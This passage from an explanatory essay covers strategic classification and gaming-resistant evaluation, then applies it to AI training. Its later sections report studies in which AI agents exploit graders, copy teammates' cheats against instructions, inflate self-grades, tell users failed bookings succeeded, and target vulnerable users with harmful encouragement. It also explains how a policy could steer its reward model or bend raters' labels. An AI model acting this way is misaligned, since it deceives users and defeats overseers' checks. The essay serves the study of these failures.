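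Wang and Huang then conclude, without proving it, that the harm increases as coverage falls. In their model, that depends on what happens to the rewards. The next table shows the share of total value lost when all qualities matter equally, again with λ = 0.5 and square-root returns.

| Share of qualities covered | Loss if the reward per covered quality stays the same | Loss if the total reward stays the same |
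|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

In the middle column, an evaluation that covers almost nothing has almost no influence, so the AI spreads its effort evenly because of its other motivation. In the last column, the evaluation puts the same pressure on fewer and fewer qualities. The last column is probably closer to what happens when a developer trains a model hard on a narrow score, so the warning may well be right. But it depends on an assumption about rewards that the axioms don't include.

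Experiments so far give little evidence about the effect of adding tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that left shortcuts open, such as reading a file of answers meant for the grader. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Simple fixes, such as blocking access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 88 per cent without lowering the models' success at the tasks.

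These exploits were largely correctable, but that does not necessarily contradict Wang and Huang's description of reward hacking as "not a correctable bug". Attacking the grading process is different from neglecting qualities that nobody grades. A model that can no longer read the answers may still write code that passes every test but is impossible to maintain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining the two problems in a single rate. Wang and Huang suggest testing their claim more directly by giving the same model progressively more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation ignores. Thaman's models all had the same fixed set of tools.

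## Who pays for a gaming-resistant rule, and how much?

In the cut-off example, raising the bar from 0.5 to 0.7 removed every error at no apparent loss to the evaluator, but it burdens deserving applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.7. They now have to go to the trouble of raising their scores to pass, when their original scores would have been enough if nobody gamed the test.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They take the lowest cost at which each deserving person could reach features that the rule accepts, then average these costs over all deserving people. The cost is zero for anyone the rule already accepts. The average includes people who would decide the change isn't worth the cost, so it doesn't depend on how people actually respond.

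In the example, acceptance is worth 1 and raising the score costs 5 per unit. With the bar at 0.7, 40 per cent of deserving people start below it. Reaching it costs them 0.5 on average, so the burden averaged over all deserving people is 0.2.

| Cut-off | Applicants misjudged | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.20 |

Raising the cut-off to gain the second ten points of accuracy adds three times as much to deserving applicants' spending on gaming as gaining the first ten. Each rise puts more of them below the cut-off and increases what those already below it must spend to reach it. Total spending on gaming is 0.1 per applicant at all three cut-offs, but it shifts entirely from undeserving applicants at a cut-off of 0.5 to deserving applicants at 0.7.

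The burden is also larger when gaming costs less. If raising the score cost 2.5 per unit, people would be willing to raise it by up to 0.4, so an error-free bar would have to be 0.9 and the burden would be 0.4. If the cost were below 2 per unit, the bar would have to be above 1, which nobody could reach if 1 is the highest possible score.

### Why accuracy and burden rise together

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. They assume that changing one's features to raise the likelihood of being deserving, given those features, always costs something, that a bigger rise costs more, and that lowering the likelihood is free. Every rule then works like a single bar, as in Hardt and colleagues' model, but here the bar is on likelihood.

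If nobody gamed, the best bar would be at 0.5, where a person is as likely to be deserving as not. Once people game, a lower bar only lets in more of the undeserving, so an evaluator who wants more accuracy has to raise it. That makes acceptance harder for everyone below the bar, including some deserving people. Any rule more accurate than the naive bar of 0.5 must therefore impose a higher burden.

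As the bar rises, accuracy improves until reaching the bar is only just worthwhile for a person with a likelihood of 0.5. Setting the bar there gives the Stackelberg rule, the most accurate rule an evaluator can commit to. The burden on deserving people also increases up to that point, so this rule is the hardest on them of all the rules worth considering. Any higher bar would be worse for both sides.

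Milli and colleagues argue that most evaluators should choose a rule somewhere between very strict and lax. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may be the least able to change how they appear to an algorithm. A very strict rule would hurt them, but a lax one would let false claims use up the aid.

Re-estimation may itself lead to a lower burden. Milli and colleagues show that the fixed-point rules form a range that ends at the Stackelberg bar. In the cut-off example, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.7. At 0.6, half of the people who move up to the bar are deserving, which is just enough to justify accepting them. An evaluator who settled on 0.6 would impose a quarter of the burden imposed at 0.7, but would misjudge 10 per cent of applicants.

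The theorem covers fixed yes-or-no rules, and other kinds of rule can avoid the trade-off. Braverman and Garg's lottery improved accuracy without making anyone worse off on average. The undeserving had been giving up 0.5 to get an acceptance worth 1, and the lottery gives them a 50% chance of acceptance without giving up anything. In Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun's hiring example, where test results are noisy, a lower standard could also help both sides.

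With graded awards, commitment can also reduce wasteful spending on gaming. In the worked case of Frankel and Kartik's model, this spending is proportional to the square of the weight on the score, so the committed weight of 0.590 reduces it by 25 per cent from the fixed point. But commitment also lowers the awards of people with the highest quality. Someone one standard deviation above average gets an award that is on average only 0.59 above the mean, compared with 0.68 at the fixed point, while people below average get more than they deserve.

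### When some groups pay more than others

The burden can be unequal even if every group is equally deserving. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same spread of quality, but its cost of raising a score is 10 per unit instead of 5. With a bar at 0.6, the burden is 0.05 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. With a bar at 0.7, the burdens are 0.2 and 0.4, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.2. Milli and colleagues prove that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, raising the bar never narrows the gap.

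A gap can also arise when costs are equal, if deserving members of one group start with worse-looking features. Grammatical mistakes in a job application may suggest carelessness in a native speaker, but careful non-native speakers make them too. Qualified non-native speakers therefore start further below the bar, and under mild conditions on costs, raising the bar widens the gap.

To see whether real data fit this pattern, Milli and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They counted a borrower as deserving if that person didn't fall 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. On this scale, lenders typically require a score of 58 for their best loan rates. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a larger share of black borrowers fell below any given cutoff.

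The researchers then assumed that each extra point costs everyone the same amount, α. Raising the bar by one point widens the gap by α times the difference between the two groups' shares below the bar. For instance, if 50 per cent of deserving black borrowers and 30 per cent of deserving white borrowers were below it, the gap would grow by 0.2α. The gap grew with the bar for every value of α they plotted, and it grew faster when they assumed that black borrowers faced higher costs per point.

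The unequal starting scores in this study are real, but the study assumes how much money or time it takes to raise a score, and nobody observed any gaming. The data therefore support the direction of the effect, but its size in dollars or hours is unknown.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study the errors that arise when gaming costs one group more than another. In their model, the evaluator knows both groups' costs but must apply the same rule to everyone. Some features are also easier to change than others. For example, a student can take a course to raise a test score but can't change last year's grades. They find that the evaluator's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some members of the disadvantaged group.

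The two groups in the cut-off example show why. Members of the first group can raise their scores by up to 0.2 and members of the second by only 0.1, so an error-free rule would need a cut-off of 0.7 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. If the groups are the same size, any single cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 gives the wrong result for 5 per cent of all applicants. The errors at 0.6 are all undeserving members of the first group who get in, and as the cut-off rises they are replaced by deserving members of the second group who are kept out, until at 0.7 all the errors are of that kind.

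Hu and colleagues prove that subsidising the group with higher costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the evaluator considers wrongful rejections worse than wrongful acceptances, and so sets the bar at 0.6. If the evaluator then pays half of the second group's costs, both groups can raise a score by 0.2, so the evaluator moves the bar to 0.7 and makes no errors. The table shows what members of the subsidised group have to pay.

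| Starting score | Cost of acceptance before the subsidy | Cost of acceptance after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 |

Nobody in the subsidised group gains, because the higher bar cancels the benefit of the subsidy. The first group loses, since its deserving members face a higher bar and its undeserving members no longer get in. The subsidy costs the evaluator 0.05 per applicant, so the evaluator profits if its loss from a wrongful acceptance is more than 1. With the subsidy in place, everyone would be at least as well off if nobody could game the score.

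A subsidy doesn't have to backfire. If the evaluator had started with a bar at 0.7 and kept it there, the same payment would have let in the deserving people the evaluator was rejecting. An evaluator who wants to help a group therefore has to commit to both the bar and the subsidy.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The accuracy losses described so far come from models or assumptions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured them with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that resembled the "digital credit" apps common in Kenya, which approve or refuse loans based on how people use their phones. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people based on a predicted characteristic, such as income or intelligence.

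In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change anything, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen payments for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. They estimated that a typical participant would send about 29 extra texts a week if paid one US cent per text, and make about two extra calls if paid one cent per call. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

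The researchers then compared two kinds of linear rule, each using at most three behaviours. The standard rules came from LASSO, a common statistical method that drops weak predictors and assumes behaviour will stay the same. The robust rules accounted for the expected gaming. To predict income, for example, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents per text sent, while the robust rule deducted about 0.1 cents and also used evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

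When the rules went live, some participants were told only that the app would pay them if it guessed that they had, for example, a high income. Others also saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

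| Situation | Error of standard rules | Error of robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Live, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Live, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Without gaming, the robust rules were about 2 per cent less accurate than the standard rules. When the formula was disclosed, they had 11 per cent less error, a statistically significant difference. Their small advantage when the formula was hidden could be due to chance.

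Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23 per cent. If an evaluator disclosed the formula and switched to robust rules at the same time, the error would be only 9.3 per cent higher than with hidden standard rules. Disclosing the robust rules raised their error by 11 per cent compared with keeping them hidden.

Participants received less money under the disclosed robust rules, an average of $3.54 a week compared with $3.96, but they also had less reason to waste effort on gaming. The researchers' estimates imply that a typical participant would spend effort worth about 2.7 cents a week on gaming the standard income rule and 0.6 cents on gaming the robust one. In Frankel and Kartik's model, too, people put less effort into faking behaviour when the reward for easily faked behaviour is weaker.

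The experiment has two main limitations. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so even with no gaming, an income rule could beat a flat payment by only about 1 per cent. On income alone, the robust rule's advantage was not statistically significant. The live test also compared the robust rules with rules that ignore gaming, which are easier to beat than rules that an evaluator keeps re-estimating. In simulations based on the measured costs, repeated re-estimation came close to the robust rules after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, it ended up worse than never re-estimating.

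Evaluators often take the simpler approach of dropping any feature that people can manipulate. *Strategic Feature Selection*, a study motivated by US health policy, notes that it is not well understood when this improves predictions. In the Kenyan simulations, dropping such features made the rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because some easily changed behaviours were still informative.

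Rough estimates of the costs may be enough. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report that their model sometimes overestimated how badly gaming would damage the standard rules, although it ranked the rules well. They conclude that the method works by avoiding rules prone to gaming, and that doing so may not require precise costs. When they replaced the measured costs with guesses from a survey, the resulting rule for income achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that their model predicted from the measured costs, but the rule for intelligence achieved none.

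### The costs side by side

The table brings together results from the theory and the experiment, each with its baseline. Only the last three rows come from real behaviour.

| Gaming-resistant rule | Baseline | Evaluator's error, from baseline to rule | Effect on the people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.7 | Cut-off of 0.5, which ignores gaming | 20% to 0% | Burden on the deserving rises from 0 to 0.2 |
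| Frankel and Kartik's committed weight | No gaming | 0 to 0.289 | Awards move closer to the average, and people spend on gaming |
| The same weight | After-the-fact best rule | 0.258 to 0.289 | Awards move closer to the average |
| The same weight | Fixed-point rule | 0.318 to 0.289 | Spending on gaming falls by 25% |
| Braverman and Garg's lottery | Fixed-point rule | 50% to 25% | Nobody is worse off on average |
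| Björkegren and colleagues' robust rules, nobody gaming | Standard rules, nobody gaming | $3.66 to $3.74 | No change in behaviour |
| The same rules, disclosed | Standard rules, disclosed | $4.64 to $4.13 | Average weekly pay falls from $3.96 to $3.54 |
| The same rules, disclosed | Standard rules, hidden | $3.78 to $4.13 | People can see how the rule judges them |

The errors are in different units, so the table can't be used to rank the rules. It shows that resisting gaming doesn't always hurt the people being judged. Raising the bar hurts them because deserving people have to clear it too, but a lottery or a lower weight on easily faked features can reduce what people spend on gaming.

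### When the evaluated party is an AI

An evaluator can include other people's costs when it chooses a rule. An early version of the Kenyan paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), has an optional term for what people spend on gaming. It notes that a profit-seeking firm may leave this term out, and so choose a different rule from the one that is best for society. The term needs rethinking for an AI system, because these economic models measure costs in money and human effort. They can help identify costs for developers and users, but they can't settle whether training could be bad for the system itself.

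The most direct counterpart of effort is computing. If a reward model favours long answers, the trained policy will write longer ones. The developer pays for the extra text during training and so has a reason to count this cost, unlike a bank that ignores what applicants spend on raising their credit scores. Later, users pay part of the cost in fees and also wait longer for answers. Giving length less weight would save money for both. Requiring a detailed justification for every answer would raise costs, because good answers would also become more expensive to produce.

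Computing costs probably do little to deter gaming, however. An applicant stops raising a score when another point is no longer worth the time or money, but once training has found a phrase that the reward model overvalues, the policy can reuse it with almost no extra computation. The main limits on the policy are the difficulty of finding the exploit and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the cut-off example, easy gaming forced the bar up until no usable bar was left. This suggests that developers will usually do better to rely on evidence that is hard to fake than to demand higher scores on evidence that is easy to fake.

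An inaccurate score in training does harm only through the policy that results, whereas a bank's error directly gives someone the wrong loan. So the 0.031 that Frankel and Kartik's evaluator loses by holding back has no exact equivalent in training. A muted reward is harmless if it still favours the best answers strongly enough for the policy to learn them, but otherwise users get worse service. A developer who ignored thumbs-up clicks, for example, would remove one incentive for flattery but also lose some evidence about which answers people found useful.

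In model training, the closest equivalent to social burden is honest outputs being marked down. If a developer penalises confident answers because earlier models bluffed, answers whose confidence is justified are penalised too. Training then makes those answers rarer, which hurts the users who needed them. The loss may be uneven, as it was between groups of borrowers, because people whose questions call for a long or confident answer would lose more than others. To estimate the loss, a developer could have experts pick out good answers without seeing the scores, then check how much the new rule lowers those answers' scores and which users asked the questions.

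## Who moves first when an AI is trained on feedback?

In most of the results so far, the evaluator moves first by publishing a rule, and everyone else reacts. In AI training the order isn't fixed. A developer can freeze a reward model and train a language model against it, or keep retraining the reward model on the language model's new outputs. In the second case the evaluator reacts to the language model, so it may no longer have the advantage of moving first.

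### The slower party leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates. If an email provider keeps the same spam filter for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past that filter. The provider moves first and can choose the filter with their reaction in mind. If the provider instead retrains the filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week, getting past today's filter gains them little, because the provider will replace it before most of the emails go out. They do better to write emails that will still get through once the filter has adapted. In effect, the spammers now move first, and the provider responds with the filter that works best against their emails.

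An evaluator that retrains quickly therefore lets the people it evaluates move first, even if it has far more data and computing power than they do. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who sometimes agreed to log off at the same time. The platform's pricing algorithm raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers then logged back on.

Leading also takes more work than following. To find the best rule to commit to, an evaluator has to try variations, leave each in place long enough for people to adapt, and compare the losses. A follower only has to refit its rule to the latest data. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, each procedure approaches the equilibrium for its order of play. One side must adapt much more slowly than the other, and the evaluated parties must learn well enough that, in hindsight, they could have gained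 little on average by sticking to any other choice.

### When both sides prefer the evaluator to follow

An evaluator can do better by letting the evaluated party move first. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, the evaluator uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Undeserving people can shift their features by up to a fixed distance, while deserving people leave theirs unchanged. Neither side does worse when the evaluated party moves first, whatever the distribution of features. In simulations with a maximum shift of 2, both sides did better with this order when 10 or 50 per cent of people were deserving. The order made no difference in the long run when 90 per cent were deserving or when the maximum shift was 1.

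The same paper gives a linear regression example. Suppose quality depends on one feature, with a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, and everyone can raise the feature by up to 2. The evaluator predicts quality by multiplying the feature by a weight θ. If everyone raises the feature by m, the average squared error, excluding unavoidable noise, is (1 − θ)² + θ²m², and each person's prediction rises by θm.

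| Who leads | Shift (m) | Weight (θ) | Evaluator's error | Rise in each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Evaluated party | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

When the evaluator leads, any positive weight makes everyone shift by the full 2, because shifting has no penalty up to that limit. Lowering the weight doesn't reduce gaming, so commitment gains nothing. The best committed weight is 0.2, which is also where re-estimation settles. When the evaluated party leads, it knows that a shift of m will bring the weight down to 1/(1 + m²). Its gain is then m/(1 + m²), which is highest when m is 1. It therefore shifts by only 1 to keep the weight higher, which also benefits the evaluator.

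This is an exception to the rule that an evaluator should always want to commit, but it doesn't contradict the earlier result that a leader does at least as well as in the simultaneous game. Here the committed rule and the fixed-point rule are equally good, and the evaluator does better than both by moving after a party that looks ahead and holds back.

However, the errors in the linear example come from an odd restriction that stops the evaluator from adding a constant to its predictions. A constant would cancel a shift that is the same for everyone. The logistic example is more robust because only undeserving people move, and their best response to any rule is also the one that hurts the evaluator most. The evaluator therefore never does worse by moving second.

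Both examples treat the evaluated parties as a single player. But one spammer among thousands gains nothing by holding back, because the filter will adapt to what the others send. Without coordination, everyone games as much as they can, and the fast evaluator returns to the fixed-point rule. The measure of the evaluated party's success also counts only what people gain by gaming, and leaves out the losses of deserving people when the evaluator has stopped relying on their best feature.

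### Reward models as leaders and followers

A policy in training is one party, so it has no coordination problem. If the developer freezes the reward model and then updates the policy thousands of times, the reward model leads. If the developer retrains the reward model almost to convergence after every small change in the policy, the policy leads.

Developers can also train the policy for a long time, collect comparisons of its new outputs, refit the reward model and repeat. Each side then responds to the other's last move without anticipating the next one. If this process settles, it reaches a fixed-point rule, whichever side is slower. Moving first helps a side only if it plans for the other's reaction. Standard training algorithms don't account for that reaction, because they treat the reward model as part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating another player this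 way is correct only if that player is not learning.

Researchers have assigned the roles both ways. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put the reward designer first. They point out that the usual loop refits the reward model as if its training data were fixed, even though the data come from a policy that the reward model has shaped. Their method accounts for how the reward changes the policy and therefore the data. In simulated robot control, it needed up to 63 per cent fewer samples. But when they apply the method to human feedback, the designer's goal is to accurately predict people's comparisons of the outputs that the reward leads the policy to produce. A reward could do well by this measure if it led to outputs that were easy to compare, just as a bold forecast made the biased coin easier to predict.

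*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* also has the provider of the reward model move first, which lets the provider publish a reward that differs from the user's actual preferences. The paper avoids Chakraborty and colleagues' method, which requires second derivatives that are impractical to compute for large language models.

The policy leads in two methods from 2024, STA-RLHF and SPAC, which the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) covers. These methods address how to train a policy when the reward model will adapt to it, while methods in which the reward leads address how to design a reward when the policy will adapt to it. The two groups don't contradict each other, because the training schedule determines which problem applies.

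Some work with a similar name is unrelated to either. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), both players are policies. The leader writes an answer, and the follower reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. The evaluator is a fixed measure of preference outside the game, so the paper doesn't address whether an evaluator should commit. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) also has two language models play each other. One writes answers that a fixed set of preference models will agree about, and the other looks for alternatives that make them disagree. The disagreements identify comparisons that human raters should check.

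### How a policy could steer its reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what a policy would do if it led and planned ahead. In their model, the developer retrains the reward model until it fits the policy's outputs as well as it can. Changing the policy then affects its future reward in two ways:

total change in reward = change from producing different outputs + change from retraining the reward model on them.

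Standard algorithms compute only the first part. Gauthier and colleagues call the second part the parameter-steering term.

A policy that planned ahead would act as if its reward were the current score plus an adjustment for how its outputs would change the reward model. This adjustment comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. An output earns a bonus if it would move the reward model in a direction that raises the average score of the policy's outputs, and a penalty if it would move the reward model the other way.

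Such a policy sounds dangerous, because it gains by making its evaluator more generous. Gauthier and colleagues argue that it would in fact correct itself. In their model each output's label reflects its true value, so retraining lowers the scores of overrated outputs and raises those of underrated ones. In a simplified version, the adjusted reward is

r − c(r − U),

where r is the output's current score, U is its true value, and c is a positive number that is larger when training on the output moves its score more. Suppose c is 0.5. An overrated output with a score of 6 and a true value of 4 has an adjusted reward of 5. An accurately scored output worth 5.5 keeps its 5.5. The standard policy would favour the overrated output, and the foresighted policy would favour the better one.

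The exact term is less reliable because it depends on how training on one output would change the scores of everything the policy writes. As a result, c in the formula is positive on average but can be negative for a particular output. If that output is overrated, it would earn a bonus even with truthful labels. The simplified version prevents this by counting only an output's effect on its own score.

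When training ignores the steering term, it can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and the developer retrains the reward model on them. By the time retraining has corrected that error, the policy has moved towards another one.

They demonstrate this in a simulation where the policy chooses ten numbers and one combination is best. The standard policy approached that combination and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The standard policy's collapse depended on a weak reward model, and largely disappeared when the researchers enlarged each of the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256. The standard policy also came close to the best combination when the reward model kept training on all its past data instead of only the latest 50 samples. A developer who retrains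 a reward model may be able to avoid collapse by giving it enough capacity and keeping the old data, without making the policy plan ahead.

### The test on a language model

Developers don't know an output's true value, so Gauthier and colleagues offer two versions of their correction, foresighted policy optimisation. The relaxed version gets that value from a simulated rater. The lookahead version compares the reward model before and after its latest retraining, and treats an output as overrated if its score fell.

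The researchers tested both on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. For each of 500 prompts, the model wrote eight short answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human raters. Afterwards, a different model judged pairs of answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

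| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed against lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The relaxed correction had the simulated rater evaluate all eight answers before choosing one, while standard training used the rater only to label the answer it had already chosen. This gave the correction an unfair advantage, so some of the improvement may come from better information rather than foresight. The simulated rater also scored each answer by the probability the original model assigned to it, so the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

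The lookahead correction is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. It won 30 per cent of all comparisons and lost 25 per cent, with a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided significance test. That significance test accounts for chance differences between questions but not between training runs, and the researchers trained each version with only one random seed. Some of the answers that changed were still poor. One question was what percentage of the brain people use. The standard model gave a figure of about 2 per cent, the relaxed version declined to answer, and the lookahead version answered that it was hard to give an exact figure.

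### What foresight rewards when answers can bend the labels

Gauthier and colleagues' policy corrects itself because the labels track true value. Human raters can be flattered, misled or persuaded, and then an answer affects its own label. Let b be the amount by which an answer raises its label above its true value. The reward model now learns towards U + b, so the adjusted reward becomes

r − c(r − U − b) = r − c(r − U) + cb.

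The extra cb rewards the policy for bending the label, so the correction that kept the policy from exploiting errors now leads it to tamper with feedback. Suppose c is still 0.5, and a persuasive answer has a true value of 4 and a current score of 5 but gets a label of 7. Its adjusted reward is 6, which beats the 5.5 of the accurately scored answer. A standard policy would prefer the accurately scored answer, because its current score is 5.5 and the persuasive answer's is 5.

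The lookahead version has the same weakness. It depends only on whether retraining raises an answer's score, which happens both when the answer was underrated and when it misled the raters. A standard policy isn't safe either. If it produces the persuasive answer often enough for the developer to collect labels for it, the reward model will learn to score it at 7, and ordinary training will then reinforce it. Foresight gives the policy an incentive to produce the answer before the reward model has learned the inflated score.

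An answer might also change how raters judge later answers, for example by getting them used to flattery. The full gradient would then have another term for the change in the raters' standards, and a foresighted policy would gain from every later label that this change made more favourable. Gauthier and colleagues' model leaves out this term because its labels come from a fixed standard. They suggest that sycophancy is an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model towards overrating its answers. But their simplified correction would penalise sycophancy if the labels were truthful, so their explanation is most convincing when flattery also influences the raters.

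Zrnic and colleagues' case for letting the evaluated party lead also depends on truthful labels, because a spammer in their model can disguise an email but can't change whether it is spam. A frozen reward model can't be steered because new labels don't change it. But its existing errors remain, and Formenti and colleagues warn that a policy will exploit errors especially when the evaluator stays fixed. A developer choosing how often to retrain therefore has to weigh the reward model's errors against the chance that the policy can influence its raters.

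### Do trained models give their best response?

A policy finds its best response by trial and error, and the penalty for moving away from its starting model keeps it from adopting that response completely. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* gives the standard formula, in which an output's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Small differences in reward therefore cause only small changes in behaviour.

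This matters for commitments that rely on narrow margins. In the inspection game, checking 35 per cent of the time kept a best responder honest by a margin of only 0.05. If the learner is instead a policy that starts out gaming half the time, with β = 0.5, then by the formula it still games 47 per cent of the time, and the evaluator averages 1.56 instead of 2.65. The evaluator's best rate of checking rises to about 71 per cent, which cuts gaming to 9 per cent and raises the evaluator's average to 2.14. Commitment still benefits the evaluator, but it needs a much larger margin.

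Having to search for an exploit can also delay it without preventing it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37, and then one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes the exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and they used it to "solve" the other 34 problems. An evaluator judging the grader by the first 57 minutes would have thought it secure. The delay may also shrink as models improve, since more capable models exploit their rewards in more sophisticated ways, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

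Models respond to examples as well as incentives. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one wrong test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most of the experiments, the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work.

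Accepting a cheat shows other agents that cheating works, so a best responder would copy it. Rejecting it should discourage them, but it deterred agents much less than the theory suggests. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised.

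The audit is stronger evidence against best response than the automatic labels are. With automatic labels, honest programs also failed the faulty test and were rejected, so a rejected cheat looked no worse than honest work. The audit note mentioned a penalty, yet two-thirds of the agents still copied the cheat. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that they learn a method from any visible cheat. Rejecting the cheat can remove the permission, but the agents have still seen code that passes the test.

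Some of this behaviour carried over to new work, but how much depended heavily on context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated on it, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 per cent against 32. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

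Behaviour also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For the OpenAI model, a warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating more than a rejection did, as long as nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. All the agents were already trained and their parameters stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show whether penalising copied cheats during training would remove the tendency to copy them.

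## Which feedback rules stop an AI from influencing its evaluator, and what do they cost?

Committing to a rule fixes how evidence determines reward, but it doesn't stop an AI from influencing the evidence. Loan applicants can change their own features but not what the bank counts as repayment. A chatbot, however, can change the people who rate it. If it flatters users until they expect flattery, a developer who keeps to the announced rule will go on rewarding flattery.

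Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this kind of feedback tampering with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a chatbot with human raters, two routes lead from an answer to its reward:

answer → quality of the answer → rating → reward

answer → rater's state → rating → reward

The rater's state includes mood, beliefs and standards. If any arrow on the lower route is missing, a chatbot that maximises reward has no incentive to change the rater, however capable it is. But a diagram can't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. Even with every arrow present, the chatbot would gain nothing by changing a rater who gave every answer full marks.

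Freezing the reward model stops new ratings from changing the reward. This removes Gauthier and colleagues' steering term but leaves the model's existing errors in place. The rules below are meant to allow learning from feedback without letting the AI raise its reward by influencing its evaluator.

### What models learn when the route is open

A model can influence its evaluator most directly when it grades its own work. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do arithmetic and summarise news stories. In one version, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an external score set the reward.

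On summaries, models whose own grades set their reward overrated their work by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.55 when the reward was external. Separating the grade from the reward therefore reduced inflation by about 0.37. Some of the remaining inflation may come from the external score, which measured how many words a summary shared with a reference version, so a decent summary could score low. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20. One model kept 75 per cent accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so learning to exploit the reward doesn't always stop a model from learning the task.

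A model can influence a human evaluator only by changing what that person sees or believes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user would approve.

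The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

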